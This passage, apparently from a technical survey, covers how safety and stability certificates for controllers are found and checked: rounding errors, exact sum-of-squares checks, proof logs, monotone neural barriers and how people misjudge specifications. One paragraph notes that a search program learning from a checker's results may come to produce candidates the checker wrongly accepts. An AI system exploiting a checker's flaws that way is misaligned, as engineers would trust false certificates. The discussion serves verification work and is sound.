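Take p = (x² − 2)² = x⁴ − 4x² + 4, with z = (1, x, x²). Its Gram matrices are

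Q = [[4, 0, t], [0, −4 − 2t, 0], [t, 0, 1]].

The middle entry is non-negative only if t ≤ −2, and the determinant of the four corner entries, 4 − t², is non-negative only if −2 ≤ t ≤ 2, so t must be exactly −2. If a solver returns −1.99999999, the middle entry is negative, and if it returns −2.00000001, the determinant is negative. Löfberg's test fails in both cases. Rounding to a simple fraction works here because it happens to give −2, but rounding to a fine fraction such as −199999999/100000000 does not work.

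Some problems have no rational solution. For example, [[2, x], [x, 1]] is positive semidefinite only if x is between −√2 and √2, while [[x, 1, 1], [1, x, 0], [1, 0, x]] is positive semidefinite only if x is at least √2. A problem that requires both has the single solution x = √2. In *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs*, Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2024) use the approximate solution to set up polynomial equations for an exact one, which need not be rational.

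Lyapunov functions can easily have this problem, because V and −V̇ are both zero at the target. If the list z contains the constant 1, the corresponding diagonal entry of Q must be zero, and so must the rest of its row. Leaving 1 out of the list fixes this, but other cases are harder to repair. Monniaux and Corbineau show that strict feasibility generally fails when one uses SOS to prove that a set of polynomial inequalities has no solution. They offer a workaround, which Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues describe as partial in *Certification of Bounds of Non-linear Functions* (2013).

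In the 2017 tests, Monniaux and Corbineau's method proved two inequalities from a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture that Martin-Dorel and Roux's method could not. Of the 18 loop invariants, Monniaux and Corbineau's method proved one and Martin-Dorel and Roux's proved eight. Exact methods are therefore worth the extra work when an inequality is tight. For most controllers, designing in some slack is better, and the physical machine needs that slack anyway.

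### Why linear programs are easier to repair

Suppose a verifier must show that no bad state exists in a region where x and y both lie between −1 and 1, and that a bad state would have to satisfy x − y ≥ 0.1 and y − x ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 0.1, which is impossible. By Farkas' lemma, whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can prove it this way, by multiplying each inequality by a suitable non-negative number and adding the results.

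The multipliers don't have to be exact. Suppose the solver returns 1 and 0.999 instead of 1 and 1. The sum is then 0.001(x − y) ≥ 0.1. Since x − y is at most 2, the left side is at most 0.002, so the contradiction remains. A checker can round the solver's multipliers to fractions and redo the sum exactly, but an SOS proof requires an exact identity, which rounding usually breaks.

This gives piecewise-affine certificates an advantage. A program can check their inequalities at every corner in exact fractions, without a solver. The mixed-integer searches that verify ReLU networks are more exposed to rounding errors, because they discard many cases based on linear programs solved in rounded arithmetic. Their solvers commonly use tolerances of around 10⁻⁶. The slack in Chen and colleagues' test is smaller, about 7 × 10⁻⁷, so the result needs an exact recheck.

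### The network on paper and the network in the machine

Because of rounding, a program that runs a neural network can give different outputs from the network's mathematical formula. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A network adds up thousands of products, and the order of addition can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs are processed at once. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different outputs for the same input on two computers.

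Rounding can undermine a proof about a neural network in two ways. The verifier's own rounding errors can make its bounds wrong even for the ideal network, which uses exact arithmetic. The bounds can also be right for the ideal network but wrong for the program that runs. Jia and Rinard found in 2020 that verifiers that neglect floating-point error can certify a network as robust when it is not. Szász and colleagues found in 2025 that correct bounds on the ideal network may be wrong for the deployed one, and that none of the verifiers they tested guaranteed correct bounds on the deployed network.

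A safety certificate must account for rounding errors in the networks that the machine runs. V usually exists only in the proof, so it is right to verify the ideal V, without rounding. The controller does run on the machine, so the model of the closed loop should include its rounding errors. If a robot also evaluates a barrier certificate while it moves, in order to override unsafe commands, the model should include those rounding errors too.

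When a computer adds up n products in any order, the rounding error is at most about nu times the sum of their absolute values, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For a unit with 50 inputs, that is 3 × 10⁻⁶ times the sum. A Lipschitz bound on the later layers then limits how much the error can grow before it reaches the output. Adding up the contributions of all layers gives a bound E on the difference between the outputs of the running controller and the ideal one. This bound assumes standard arithmetic at a known precision, so it does not cover a chip that silently switches to a coarser format.

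The proof can then treat E as a disturbance. For the pendulum in the first section, an error of E in the torque changes the angular acceleration by at most E/(mL²), so it changes the rate at which V falls by at most |∂V/∂ω|·E/(mL²). The decrease condition needs at least that much slack. In Schwan and colleagues' power converter, the ideal network uses 0.073 of the permitted error of 0.1, which leaves 0.027 for rounding.

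Near the target, there is never enough slack to absorb the rounding error. V typically falls at a rate proportional to |x|², while the effect of the controller's rounding shrinks only in proportion to |x|. Within some distance proportional to E, the rounding effect can therefore exceed the decrease in V. The proof then shows only that the system reaches a small neighbourhood of the target and stays there. The real machine may never settle at the target either, because rounded controller outputs can keep it jittering nearby.

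Calculating V can also introduce rounding errors in this area. Yang and colleagues' neural certificate contains the difference φ(x) − φ(0). If φ(0) is about 1, single precision stores both values with errors of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so any smaller difference between them is noise. Double precision greatly reduces these errors but is slower on most graphics processors.

### Rounding outwards

A verifier can protect its own bounds from rounding errors with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. After every operation, the verifier rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value always lies between them.

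Preciado's verifier for contraction metrics uses this method. For his hand-picked metric, the determinant 17.28 − 4x₁² has to be positive. Suppose x₁ is between 1.9 and 2 and the computer keeps only three digits:

- 17.28 becomes the interval from 17.2 to 17.3.
- 4x₁² lies between 14.44 and 16, which becomes 14.4 to 16.0.
- The difference lies between 17.2 − 16.0 = 1.2 and 17.3 − 14.4 = 2.9.

The interval contains the true range, 1.28 to 2.84, and its lower bound of 1.2 proves that the determinant is positive. Ordinary rounding would turn 17.28 into 17.3 and give a lower bound of 1.3, which is false because the determinant can be as low as 1.28. An error this small rarely matters, but it may matter for some box when a verifier checks millions of them.

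Constants and functions need the same care. Preciado's power-generator model contains sin(δ + π/3), so the verifier needs an interval that contains π and a sine routine with guaranteed bounds. Interval arithmetic also ignores dependencies between quantities, as the crudest bound on the two-neuron network did. This can make its bounds too loose, so the verifier may have to split the box. dReal, whose tolerance an earlier section described, also uses interval methods.

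Many fast neural-network verifiers round to the nearest floating-point number because graphics processors are built for that. Their users assume that the accumulated error is smaller than the slack. This is usually reasonable when the slack is 0.01, but much less so when it is 10⁻⁷. If a verifier reports the smallest slack it found, readers can judge whether the assumption is reasonable.

### Proof logs and small checkers

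We don't have to trust a verifier if it outputs a proof that a simpler program can check. Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks, can produce such a proof. The two-neuron network from the section on neural certificates shows what one contains. A state is bad if the output F is zero or less, and the proof rules out bad states by splitting the interval at x = 0. On the left, F = 0.3, so a bad state would require 0.3 ≤ 0, which is false. On the right, F = x + 0.3, so a bad state would require x ≤ −0.3. Adding this to x ≥ 0 gives 0 ≤ −0.3, which is also false.

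For a larger network, the log is a tree of such cases with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and that each sum ends in a contradiction. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its cases. Researchers have written a checker for Marabou's logs in Imandra, a language that can also be used to prove programs correct, and proved that the checker accepts only valid proofs. But the log grows with the number of branches, so a search that took many hours may produce a very large proof.

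How much has to be right for a proof to count therefore depends on the form of the certificate:

| Certificate | What the checker does | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic or SOS polynomial in fractions | multiplies out polynomials and tests matrices exactly | a short program for exact arithmetic |
| SOS polynomial in decimals | measures the residual and runs Cholesky with a margin | the theorem on rounding errors, and floating-point arithmetic that follows the standard |
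| Piecewise-affine function | evaluates inequalities at every corner in fractions | exact arithmetic and the bounds on curvature |
| Neural network with a proof log | adds up inequalities on every branch | the checker and the system that proved it correct |
| Neural network without a log | nothing, as there is no separate checker | the whole verifier, its libraries, the compiler and the graphics processor |

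Each of these proofs also depends on translating the system correctly into the checker's input. For a neural controller, the translation has to account for the rounding described above.

A proof assistant can reduce what must be trusted, but it takes more work. The proof of Rump's theorem takes six pages on paper and about 5,100 lines in Rocq. Making a proof assistant faster can increase what must be trusted. In January 2020, Rocq's developers gave it direct access to the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which made individual operations about a hundred times faster. Proofs that use this feature also depend on the processor. Roux, who worked on the change, notes that the developers had to take care that details such as signed zeros did not make the proof assistant itself unsound.

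## Can a certificate be expressive and still cheap to check?

A verifier for a neural certificate spends much of its time ruling out behaviour that the network never shows, because an ordinary network's design does little to limit how its output varies from state to state. Researchers can reduce this work by restricting the network to functions that suit the system, or by training the network on the bounds that the verifier will compute. They can also use a network only to search for a certificate, and require the certificate itself to be a short formula.

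### Systems that preserve order

For two states x and y, x ≤ y means that no variable is larger in x than in y. A system that moves in steps is monotone if x ≤ y implies that the next states are in the same order. Standard traffic models are monotone because more cars on one stretch of road never lead to fewer on another. Networks of oscillators whose angles stay close together are also monotone, since each oscillator pulls its neighbours' angles towards its own. An unsafe set is upward closed if raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe, as when a road counts as congested above a certain density.

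For monotone systems with upward-closed unsafe sets, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* proves that the system is safe if and only if it has a barrier certificate B that is monotone, meaning B(x) ≤ B(y) whenever x ≤ y. Every safe system of this kind therefore still has a certificate when the search is restricted to monotone functions.

To see why, suppose the system is safe. Let B be 0 on every state that the system can reach or that lies below a reachable state, and 1 everywhere else.

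- B is monotone, because the set contains everything below each of its members.
- The set contains no unsafe state. Such a state would lie below a reachable state, which would then be unsafe too.
- The system can't leave the set. If x lies below a reachable state y, the state after x lies below the state after y, which is also reachable.

This proves that B exists but doesn't help to compute it, since nobody knows the reachable set in advance. The researchers therefore train a network to serve as B.

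Monotonicity also makes the network easy to check. The check divides the state space into boxes. Every state in a box lies below the box's top corner, so its next state lies below the corner's next state, and B is no larger at the state's next state than at the corner's. Simulating one step from the corner therefore gives an upper bound on B one step later for the whole box, and the check needs a simulator but no formula for the dynamics.

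Suppose, for example, that each step sets every variable to 0.8 times the average of all the variables, that no variable is ever negative, and that the system is unsafe if any variable exceeds 0.5. Let B be the largest variable. In the safe state with the highest values, every variable is 0.5, and one step later every variable is 0.4. Whether there are two variables or ten thousand, this single evaluation proves that no safe state can lead to an unsafe one.

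The oscillator network with 13,659 variables took 787 seconds and 13,666 samples. In all four oscillator tests with published sample counts, the number of samples equals the number of variables plus seven, probably because each variable adds one box of states in which that variable is too large. A competing method that relies on Lipschitz bounds would have needed at least on the order of 2¹³⁶⁵⁹ samples.

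The control problem was easier than its impressive scale suggests. The task included finding a controller, but in systems of this kind lower inputs lead to lower states, so if any controller keeps the system safe, one that always applies the lowest permitted input does too.

A network with non-negative weights and increasing activations is automatically monotone, but with ReLU units it is also convex, which is too restrictive. The paper's design takes the minimum of several monotone branches and can approximate any monotone function with bounded slopes. It certified a population model with 2,000 variables in 62 seconds, while two older monotone designs of similar size did not succeed within 12 hours. The paper doesn't conclude that the older designs lack expressiveness, and the new one may just be easier to train.

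### How many boxes are enough

The number of samples grows only linearly with the number of variables if the number of boxes stays fixed. But the number of boxes isn't guaranteed to stay fixed, as a traffic model with two road segments shows. Densities range from 0 to 50, start at 10 or less, and are unsafe above 40. With four boxes the check fails, because one step from the corner (40, 40) takes the first density to about 41.7. A program that split the boxes automatically until the check passed ended up with 103,000 boxes.

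Yet one well-placed box is enough. The model moves from (25, 25) to about (24.8, 24.8), so densities that start below 25 stay below 25, and the larger of the two densities is a valid certificate. The program used 103,000 boxes because of how it searched, not because the system is difficult.

The researchers' own remedy requires B to stay below its threshold at a step only when it has done so for the previous K steps, rather than at every step. They check the first K steps from the starting states separately. With K = 100, the original four boxes were enough, and training took 0.05 seconds. A traffic network with 1,000 segments needed K = 50,000 and 151,001 samples.

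### When the order breaks down

Many systems are not monotone. If a hanging pendulum swings further to the right, for example, gravity pulls it harder to the left, so a larger angle leads to a lower velocity. Many unsafe sets, such as an obstacle in the middle of a room or the angles beyond a pendulum's left and right limits, are not upward closed.

The paper points out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The usual way is to track a lower and an upper bound for each variable, which doubles the number of variables. The theorem then applies to the bounds rather than the system itself, and the bounds may be far too loose. Take a system that at each step replaces x₁ with 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂ and x₂ with 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂. The state turns by 45 degrees and moves 15% closer to the origin, so the system is stable. But if we know each variable only to within an interval of width w, the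 new intervals have width 1.2w, so the bounds spread with every step and soon prove nothing. All the systems in the paper's experiments were already monotone.

Even for those, someone has to know that the system is monotone, usually from its physics. A finite number of simulator queries can't establish monotonicity, and the proof doesn't hold if the assumption is wrong.

### Training on the verifier's own bounds

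The counterexample loop trains a certificate on individual states where it fails. But the verifier checks boxes of states, and its bound on a box can be loose even if the certificate holds at every state inside. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on the bounds instead. Bound propagation is differentiable, so training can lower the verifier's bound directly.

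A bound over the whole region would be too loose to use, so training starts with tens of thousands of boxes. After each pass through the data, the program halves every box that still fails, along whichever axis lowers the loss most. When training ends, the verifier starts from these boxes instead of the whole region.

The table compares the results with those of Yang and colleagues, who used the counterexample loop. Sizes are volumes of the certified region, in each system's own units.

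| System | Variables | Counterexample loop | Certified training | Boxes the verifier visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 in 33 s | 505 in 1.8 s | 12 |
| Path following, loose steering limit | 2 | 18.3 in 39 s | 20.8 in 3.0 s | 60,079 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 3.29 in 1.1 h | 54.4 in 49 s | 154 million |
| Drone with lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ in 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ in 0.8 h | 2.7 billion |

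For the drone with lidar, the region grew 164-fold, which in eight dimensions means it reaches about 1.9 times as far in each direction. Shi and colleagues kept the model sizes that Yang and colleagues used, so the gains come from training rather than from a richer class of certificate. As in Li and colleagues' tests, though, some of the gain may be due to better controllers. In effect, the training searches a large class of certificates for ones that are easy to check.

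Keeping the training boxes was essential for the hardest task. Without them, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours. Training took two hours and ended with about 20 million boxes, 6% of which still needed splitting. The boxes have to fill the state space, so the method postpones the exponential growth but does not remove it. Shi and colleagues tested only systems with up to eight variables and name this as a limitation.

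### When a loss of zero is the proof

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* removes the separate verifier. Its loss penalises guaranteed bounds on three quantities: the lowest value of B on the unsafe states, its highest value on the starting states, and its highest rate of change where B = 0. If all three penalties are zero, the barrier is valid.

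The surface B = 0 moves whenever training changes the weights, so at each step the program splits the state space, discards the parts that provably contain no zero of B, and bounds the rate of change on the rest.

The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 test problems. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 seconds on average. Fossil, which uses the counterexample loop, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. The sum-of-squares program PRoTECT took 67.8 seconds. But on a two-variable system with an exponential in its dynamics, the method took 19.0 seconds, while Fossil took 0.1 seconds.

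Another test varied the size of the network and kept the settings for bounding the zero surface fixed. The table gives the success rate and average time over ten runs.

| System | No hidden layer | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 4 variables | 100%, 0.6 s | 90%, 48 s | 30%, 146 s |
| Polynomial, 3 variables | 50%, 5.1 s | 100%, 1.2 s | 80%, 19 s |
| Exponential, 2 variables | 0% | 60%, 8.8 s | 90%, 12 s |

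A network without a hidden layer is a linear function plus a constant. It was the best choice for the linear system but useless for the exponential one. Where a simple certificate exists, the larger networks took up to 240 times as long and failed more often, even though they can also represent any linear function. The kind of dynamics mattered more than the number of variables.

When training and verification are merged, users must also trust the training program. A user who doesn't want to do so can give the finished network to an independent verifier.

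### A quadratic core with a neural correction

Near the target, a neural Lyapunov function leaves the verifier almost no margin for error. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos add a quadratic term to the neural one, giving the certificate V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)|² + xᵀPx, and choose P so that ordinary algebra is enough to verify the certificate in this region.

Let g be the gradient of the network φ at the target, written as a column. Close to the target, φ(x) − φ(0) is approximately gᵀx, so the neural term is approximately xᵀggᵀx. They set

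P = αP₁ − ggᵀ,

where P₁ is the quadratic certificate of the linear approximation, with AᵀP₁ + P₁A = −I. The two copies of ggᵀ cancel, which leaves V ≈ αxᵀP₁x and a rate of change of about −α|x|². Choosing α large enough keeps P positive definite. Bounds on the second derivatives of the dynamics and the network then give a radius within which V is certain to decrease, and dReal only has to check the states further out.

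This gives a proof of convergence to the target itself, which many neural methods lack. But the formula is large, because the network has 512 hidden units and about 2,000 parameters. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos tested it on two systems with two variables each and excluded a radius of 10⁻⁴ from the dReal check. Their plots show regions clearly larger than those of the best quadratics they found, but they give no areas or running times, so we can't compare the gain in size with the added computation.

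### One certificate for many vehicles

In a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another, each vehicle reacts mainly to those nearby. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) give each vehicle its own small Lyapunov function and barrier certificate instead of training one large pair for the whole platoon. They train and verify these with the neural network verifier Marabou.

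| Vehicles | Trained from scratch | Reused from three vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,223 s | 2,223 s |
| 6 | 7,207 s | not reported |
| 30 | timed out | 2,223 s |
| 300 | timed out | 2,223 s |

The theorem behind the reuse does not quite support the last two rows. As Zhou and colleagues state it, every vehicle in the new platoon must correspond to a different vehicle in the certified one, with the same dynamics and neighbours. The theorem can therefore cover a move to a shorter platoon but not to a longer one, because a certified platoon of three has too few vehicles to match each of 300 with a different one.

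One could let all the vehicles in the middle share a counterpart, but stability then needs another check. The small Lyapunov functions limit one another through inequalities such as

V̇ᵢ ≤ −1.7Vᵢ + Vᵢ₋₁ + Vᵢ₊₁.

The platoon is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix of these coefficients has a negative real part. For three vehicles, the largest eigenvalue is −1.7 + √2, or about −0.29, so the inequalities prove stability. For 300 vehicles it is about +0.30, and the same inequalities do not prove stability. If the first coefficient were −2.1, the proof would work for a platoon of any length, because each vehicle's own decay would outweigh the combined influence of its neighbours. Testing the matrix is quick even for 300 vehicles, so reuse is sound as long as someone runs the test. The barrier certificates don't need this eigenvalue condition.

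Another weakness of the proof is that it may underestimate the approximation error. Zhou and colleagues verify neural approximations of the vehicles' dynamics and allow for the largest error found on a grid of states, but the error could be larger between grid points.

### Letting a network choose the terms

A network can also help to find a certificate without being part of it. In a sum-of-squares proof zᵀQz, the size of Q depends on the length of z, the list of products of variables, and many entries of that list often turn out to be unnecessary. For example,

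x¹⁰ − 2x⁵y + y² + 1 = (x⁵ − y)² + 1

needs only x⁵, y and 1. The full list for degree 10 in two variables has 21 entries, and a standard geometric rule cuts it to seven. With three, Q has only six distinct entries instead of 231.

In *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict a nearly minimal list from the polynomial. They generated more than 100 million sums of squares as training examples, which is easy because you can start with the squares and multiply them out. On more than 200 sets of test problems, they report speed-ups of over 100 times over the best existing solvers, and solutions to some problems on which those solvers fail.

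The transformer can't cause a false proof, because any proof the solver finds has the same form as any other sum-of-squares proof and is subject to the usual exact check. A list that leaves out a necessary term only wastes time, since the solver then finds no valid Q and a fallback procedure takes over. The method doesn't help with polynomials that are non-negative but not sums of squares, because no list of terms works for them.

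### Coefficients that have to be exact

Numerical searches have trouble when only exact coefficients work. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions*, give the example

dx₁/dt = −x₁³ + x₁⁵x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂³ − x₁⁶

and look for a certificate V = ax₁² + bx₂² + cx₁x₂ that works for every starting state. Its rate of change V̇ has degree 7, and the terms of degree 7 are

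2(a − b)x₁⁶x₂ − cx₁⁷ + cx₁⁵x₂².

These terms dominate far from the origin, and they change sign when x does. V̇ can therefore be negative everywhere only if they vanish, which requires c = 0 and a = b. This leaves V = x₁² + x₂², up to a constant factor, with V̇ = −2x₁⁴ − 2x₂⁴.

Gradient descent on sampled states is very unlikely to find this answer. If it returns a = 1.000001, b = 1 and c = 0, V̇ is negative at every sample between −10 and 10 except the origin, but positive at (130, 130). Liu and Fitzsimmons therefore apply algebraic rules of this kind before any numerical search. The rules also leave fewer unknowns, and complete SMT searches become slow with more than about three. The difficulty is specific to global proofs, because slightly wrong coefficients often do no harm on a bounded region.

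They also make it possible to keep a simple V that sometimes stops decreasing. For

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁³ − x₂³,

The certificate V = x₁⁴ + 2x₂² changes at the rate −4x₂⁴, which is zero whenever x₂ = 0. There, the next three derivatives of V are also zero, but the fifth is −96x₁¹², which is negative unless the system is at its target. So V starts to fall again at once, and the system converges. An SMT solver can check this condition on the derivatives, so there is no need to search for a more complicated V that decreases everywhere.

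### Learning to guess whole formulas

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat went further in *Discovering Lyapunov Functions with Transformers* (2023), training transformers to produce a Lyapunov function V from a system's equations. Few solved examples exist, so they generated training data backwards, picking V first and then building a system around it. Movement against the gradient of V makes V fall, and movement at right angles to the gradient leaves it unchanged, so any mixture of the two gives a system for which V works. Liu and Fitzsimmons' first example has this structure. Its terms x₁⁵x₂ and −x₁⁶ give movement at right angles to the gradient of x₁² + x₂², so they disappear from V̇.

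*Global Lyapunov Functions* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that their models did better than existing solvers and human participants on polynomial systems and found new Lyapunov functions for non-polynomial systems. Zou and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a transformer from scratch for each problem, and have found formulas for systems with up to ten variables.

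The backward method builds systems around a known V, and these may not resemble the systems engineers need to certify. A model that does well on them can therefore do badly in practice. As with the choice of terms, though, a poor guess does no damage if a reliable method checks it.

### What cheap search changes

AI systems now write long proofs that Lean can check. As finding certificates and proofs becomes cheaper, the checker matters more, for two reasons.

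Checking time matters when a program proposes thousands of candidates, because each one has to be verified. Testing a small matrix in exact rational arithmetic takes less than a second, while verifying the drone with lidar took 0.8 hours, even after training designed to speed up verification.

The other problem is the number of chances to go wrong. If a checker wrongly accepts one invalid certificate in a million, an engineer who submits ten candidates will almost certainly never get a false certificate. A program that submits ten million invalid candidates will get about ten on average. If the program also learns from the checker's results, it may produce more of the candidates that the checker wrongly accepts. Both problems are reasons to prefer certificates with small, exact checkers, such as quadratics and polynomials with fractional coefficients.

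Search that takes little compute also weakens one of the main arguments for neural certificates, that gradient descent can train them when no convex method applies. If a transformer can generate a suitable formula, training a network may be unnecessary. The benefit is greatest when the dynamics are themselves short formulas. If the controller is a neural network, verification must still cover that network, even when the certificate is quadratic.

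However, some stable systems have no quadratic or polynomial certificate for a search to find. They may still have a short certificate of another form, such as the one with a logarithm in the section on polynomials. Standard solvers don't search for formulas like this, but a language model can propose one and write the proof that it works. The proof assistant's kernel can then check that proof without a special verifier for logarithms.

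## Can people tell whether a certificate proves the right thing?

A certificate that passes an exact check proves only its specification. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A car drives along a straight road in a crosswind, and a neural network corrects its sideways velocity once per time step. The specification assumes that the wind shifts by at most 1 per step and that the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The claim is that the car never leaves the road, whose edges are 3 from the middle.

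Even with a valid proof of this claim, the car can crash:

- The model may be wrong. If a gust shifts the wind by 4 in one step, it can blow the car off the road.
- The unsafe set may omit a hazard. If a lorry is parked on the road, the car can hit it without ever leaving the road.
- The certified region may exclude states that matter. The proof covers cars that start near the middle and roughly parallel to the road, so a car that joins at a sharp angle has no guarantee.

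Preciado points out a less obvious case of the last problem. A contraction metric's guarantee applies to neighbouring trajectories. Extending it to two trajectories that start far apart requires a path between their starting points such that every trajectory starting on the path stays in the region, not just the original two.

### The specification, the certificate and the proof

A person who wants to know whether the car is safe could read the specification, the certificate or the proof. The specification consists of the equations of motion, the two assumptions, the starting states and the edges of the road. A suitable certificate is the inequality

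|position + velocity + wind| < 2,

together with the fact that the last sensor reading was within 3.25 of the middle. The sum is the position the car would reach at the next step if the wind held steady.

A neural network verifier proves that, whenever the last two readings are within 3.25 of the middle, the network's correction is within 1.25 of the previous reading minus twice the new one. The rest of the proof is arithmetic. With perfect readings, such a correction would bring the sum to within 1.25 of zero. Sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the sum stays below 2. The wind can then shift by 1, which puts the car less than 3 from the middle. The next reading is therefore within 3.25, so the same argument applies at every later step.

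A machine can check the certificate and the proof. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) defines success as a certificate showing that the specification holds on the model. Engineers use a separate term, validation, for checking whether the specification matches what people want. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

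### What a reader can see in each kind of certificate

A reader can learn a lot from an ellipse. The hanging pendulum's certificate was (3/2)x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² < 10, where x₁ is the angle and x₂ the velocity. The term x₁x₂ is positive when the pendulum swings away from the bottom, so the certificate allows less speed in that direction. At an angle of 1 radian, it allows speeds up to about 2.5 outwards and 3.5 inwards. When there are too many variables to plot, the reader can still calculate the limit on each one. On the set xᵀPx ≤ c, the largest value of variable i is √(c·(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ), where (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of P.

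Some polynomials are easy to understand, such as x⁴ + y⁴ or a pendulum's energy written in sines and cosines. If a polynomial has hundreds of coefficients, a reader has to plot slices of it. With a table of cells, a reader can look up what is certified at any particular place but can't see the certificate's overall shape. A reader can learn almost nothing from a network's weights.

However, a computer can evaluate and plot any of these functions, so with two variables the boundary of a neural certificate is as easy to read as an ellipse. With six variables, a short formula still gives the extent of an ellipsoid, but finding the extent of a network's region takes another verification run.

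### Does a checked certificate need to be readable?

The counterargument is that once a machine has checked a certificate, its form doesn't affect what has been proved. If the starting states and unsafe states are fixed in advance, a quadratic barrier and a neural barrier prove the same statement. Even a reader who fully understands the barrier can't tell from it whether the unsafe states leave out a hazard, such as a collision with a lorry.

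This argument is convincing for barrier certificates but weaker for regions of attraction. A certified region of attraction is the set V < c, so nobody can say what has been proved without describing V. One solution is to have the machine prove a simpler statement about V. For example, the pendulum's region contains every state with an angle below 60 degrees and a speed below 2.4. A reader can use this statement without seeing V, and the same approach works for a network.

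A readable certificate can also show why a system is safe. Engineers have usually built Lyapunov functions by hand from the physics, often as a form of energy, so an odd-looking term might reveal a mistake in the model. *Learning interpretable and stable dynamical models via mixed-integer Lyapunov-constrained optimization* (2026) extends this idea to models learned from data, writing both the equations of motion and the Lyapunov function as combinations of simple terms and fitting both at the same time. On a damped pendulum and a pair of coupled oscillators, the fitted models predicted noisy data better than existing interpretable methods. The method imposes the Lyapunov conditions only along the training trajectories, so the result still needs a proof. Its main benefit for validation may be a readable model, since the model is part of the specification.

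On balance, readability matters most in the specification and the description of the certified region. People may still misjudge these even when they are short and formal.

### How often people approve the wrong specification

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), which expresses requirements over time, such as reaching a goal within 20 steps while always keeping away from an opponent. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, each with a specification for one team's movements. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet the specification.

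On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed a loss. Translating the formulas into indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

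Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) had already studied misconceptions about a related logic among students and researchers. Its participants did better than Siu and colleagues' did, but they had the easier task of judging whether one sequence of events satisfies a formula. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data, they found signs of the same bias towards saying yes.

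In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people whether a specification guaranteed a win in a similar game. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. The average score was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Two groups had to draw example paths before answering, to make them think about what the specification allowed. They took about twice as long as the control group, but their scores of 66% and 67% were not significantly different from the control group's 62%. With about 15 people per group in the analysis, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

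The drawn paths suggest why the exercise helped so little. People who wrongly approved a flawed specification had usually drawn paths that satisfied it and won, when they needed to check whether any path that satisfied it could lose. One participant took the better approach of trying to lose: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

Programmers have similar trouble with specifications written by AI. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a line of code meant to describe a correct output. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct lines but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and experience did not predict accuracy. For one function, which returns the elements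 two lists share, 92% recognised the correct line but only 10% spotted the incorrect one.

None of these percentages applies directly to certificates, because a list of starting and unsafe states is probably easier to understand than a formula about time, while a real machine is much harder to understand than a game on a grid. In two of the three experiments, people were worst at spotting flawed specifications. This is more worrying than the percentages themselves, because a proof cannot catch those errors.

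### Explanations, translations and shared languages

Explaining a certificate in plain English may help people judge whether it proves the right thing, but only if the explanation is accurate. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) trained one small network to write explanations and another to reconstruct the certificate from the explanation alone. An explanation fails if the reconstruction contains a fact that the original certificate doesn't. The certificates concern financial workflows with 207 named states. Some certificates are sets of states that a process can't leave, which play the same role as barriers.

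Of the trained system's 420 test explanations, 90.0% passed, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of general language models. The comparison favours the trained system, which could choose among 37 versions of many explanations, while each pair of language models had one attempt. With a single setting, only 61.7% of the trained system's explanations passed. It scored 82.4% with unfamiliar sentence templates. Rodriguez and colleagues leave a formal test with human readers to future work.

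In the experiment with programmers, adding a plain-English comment did not make them more accurate overall. When the comment left out a condition, they were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment.

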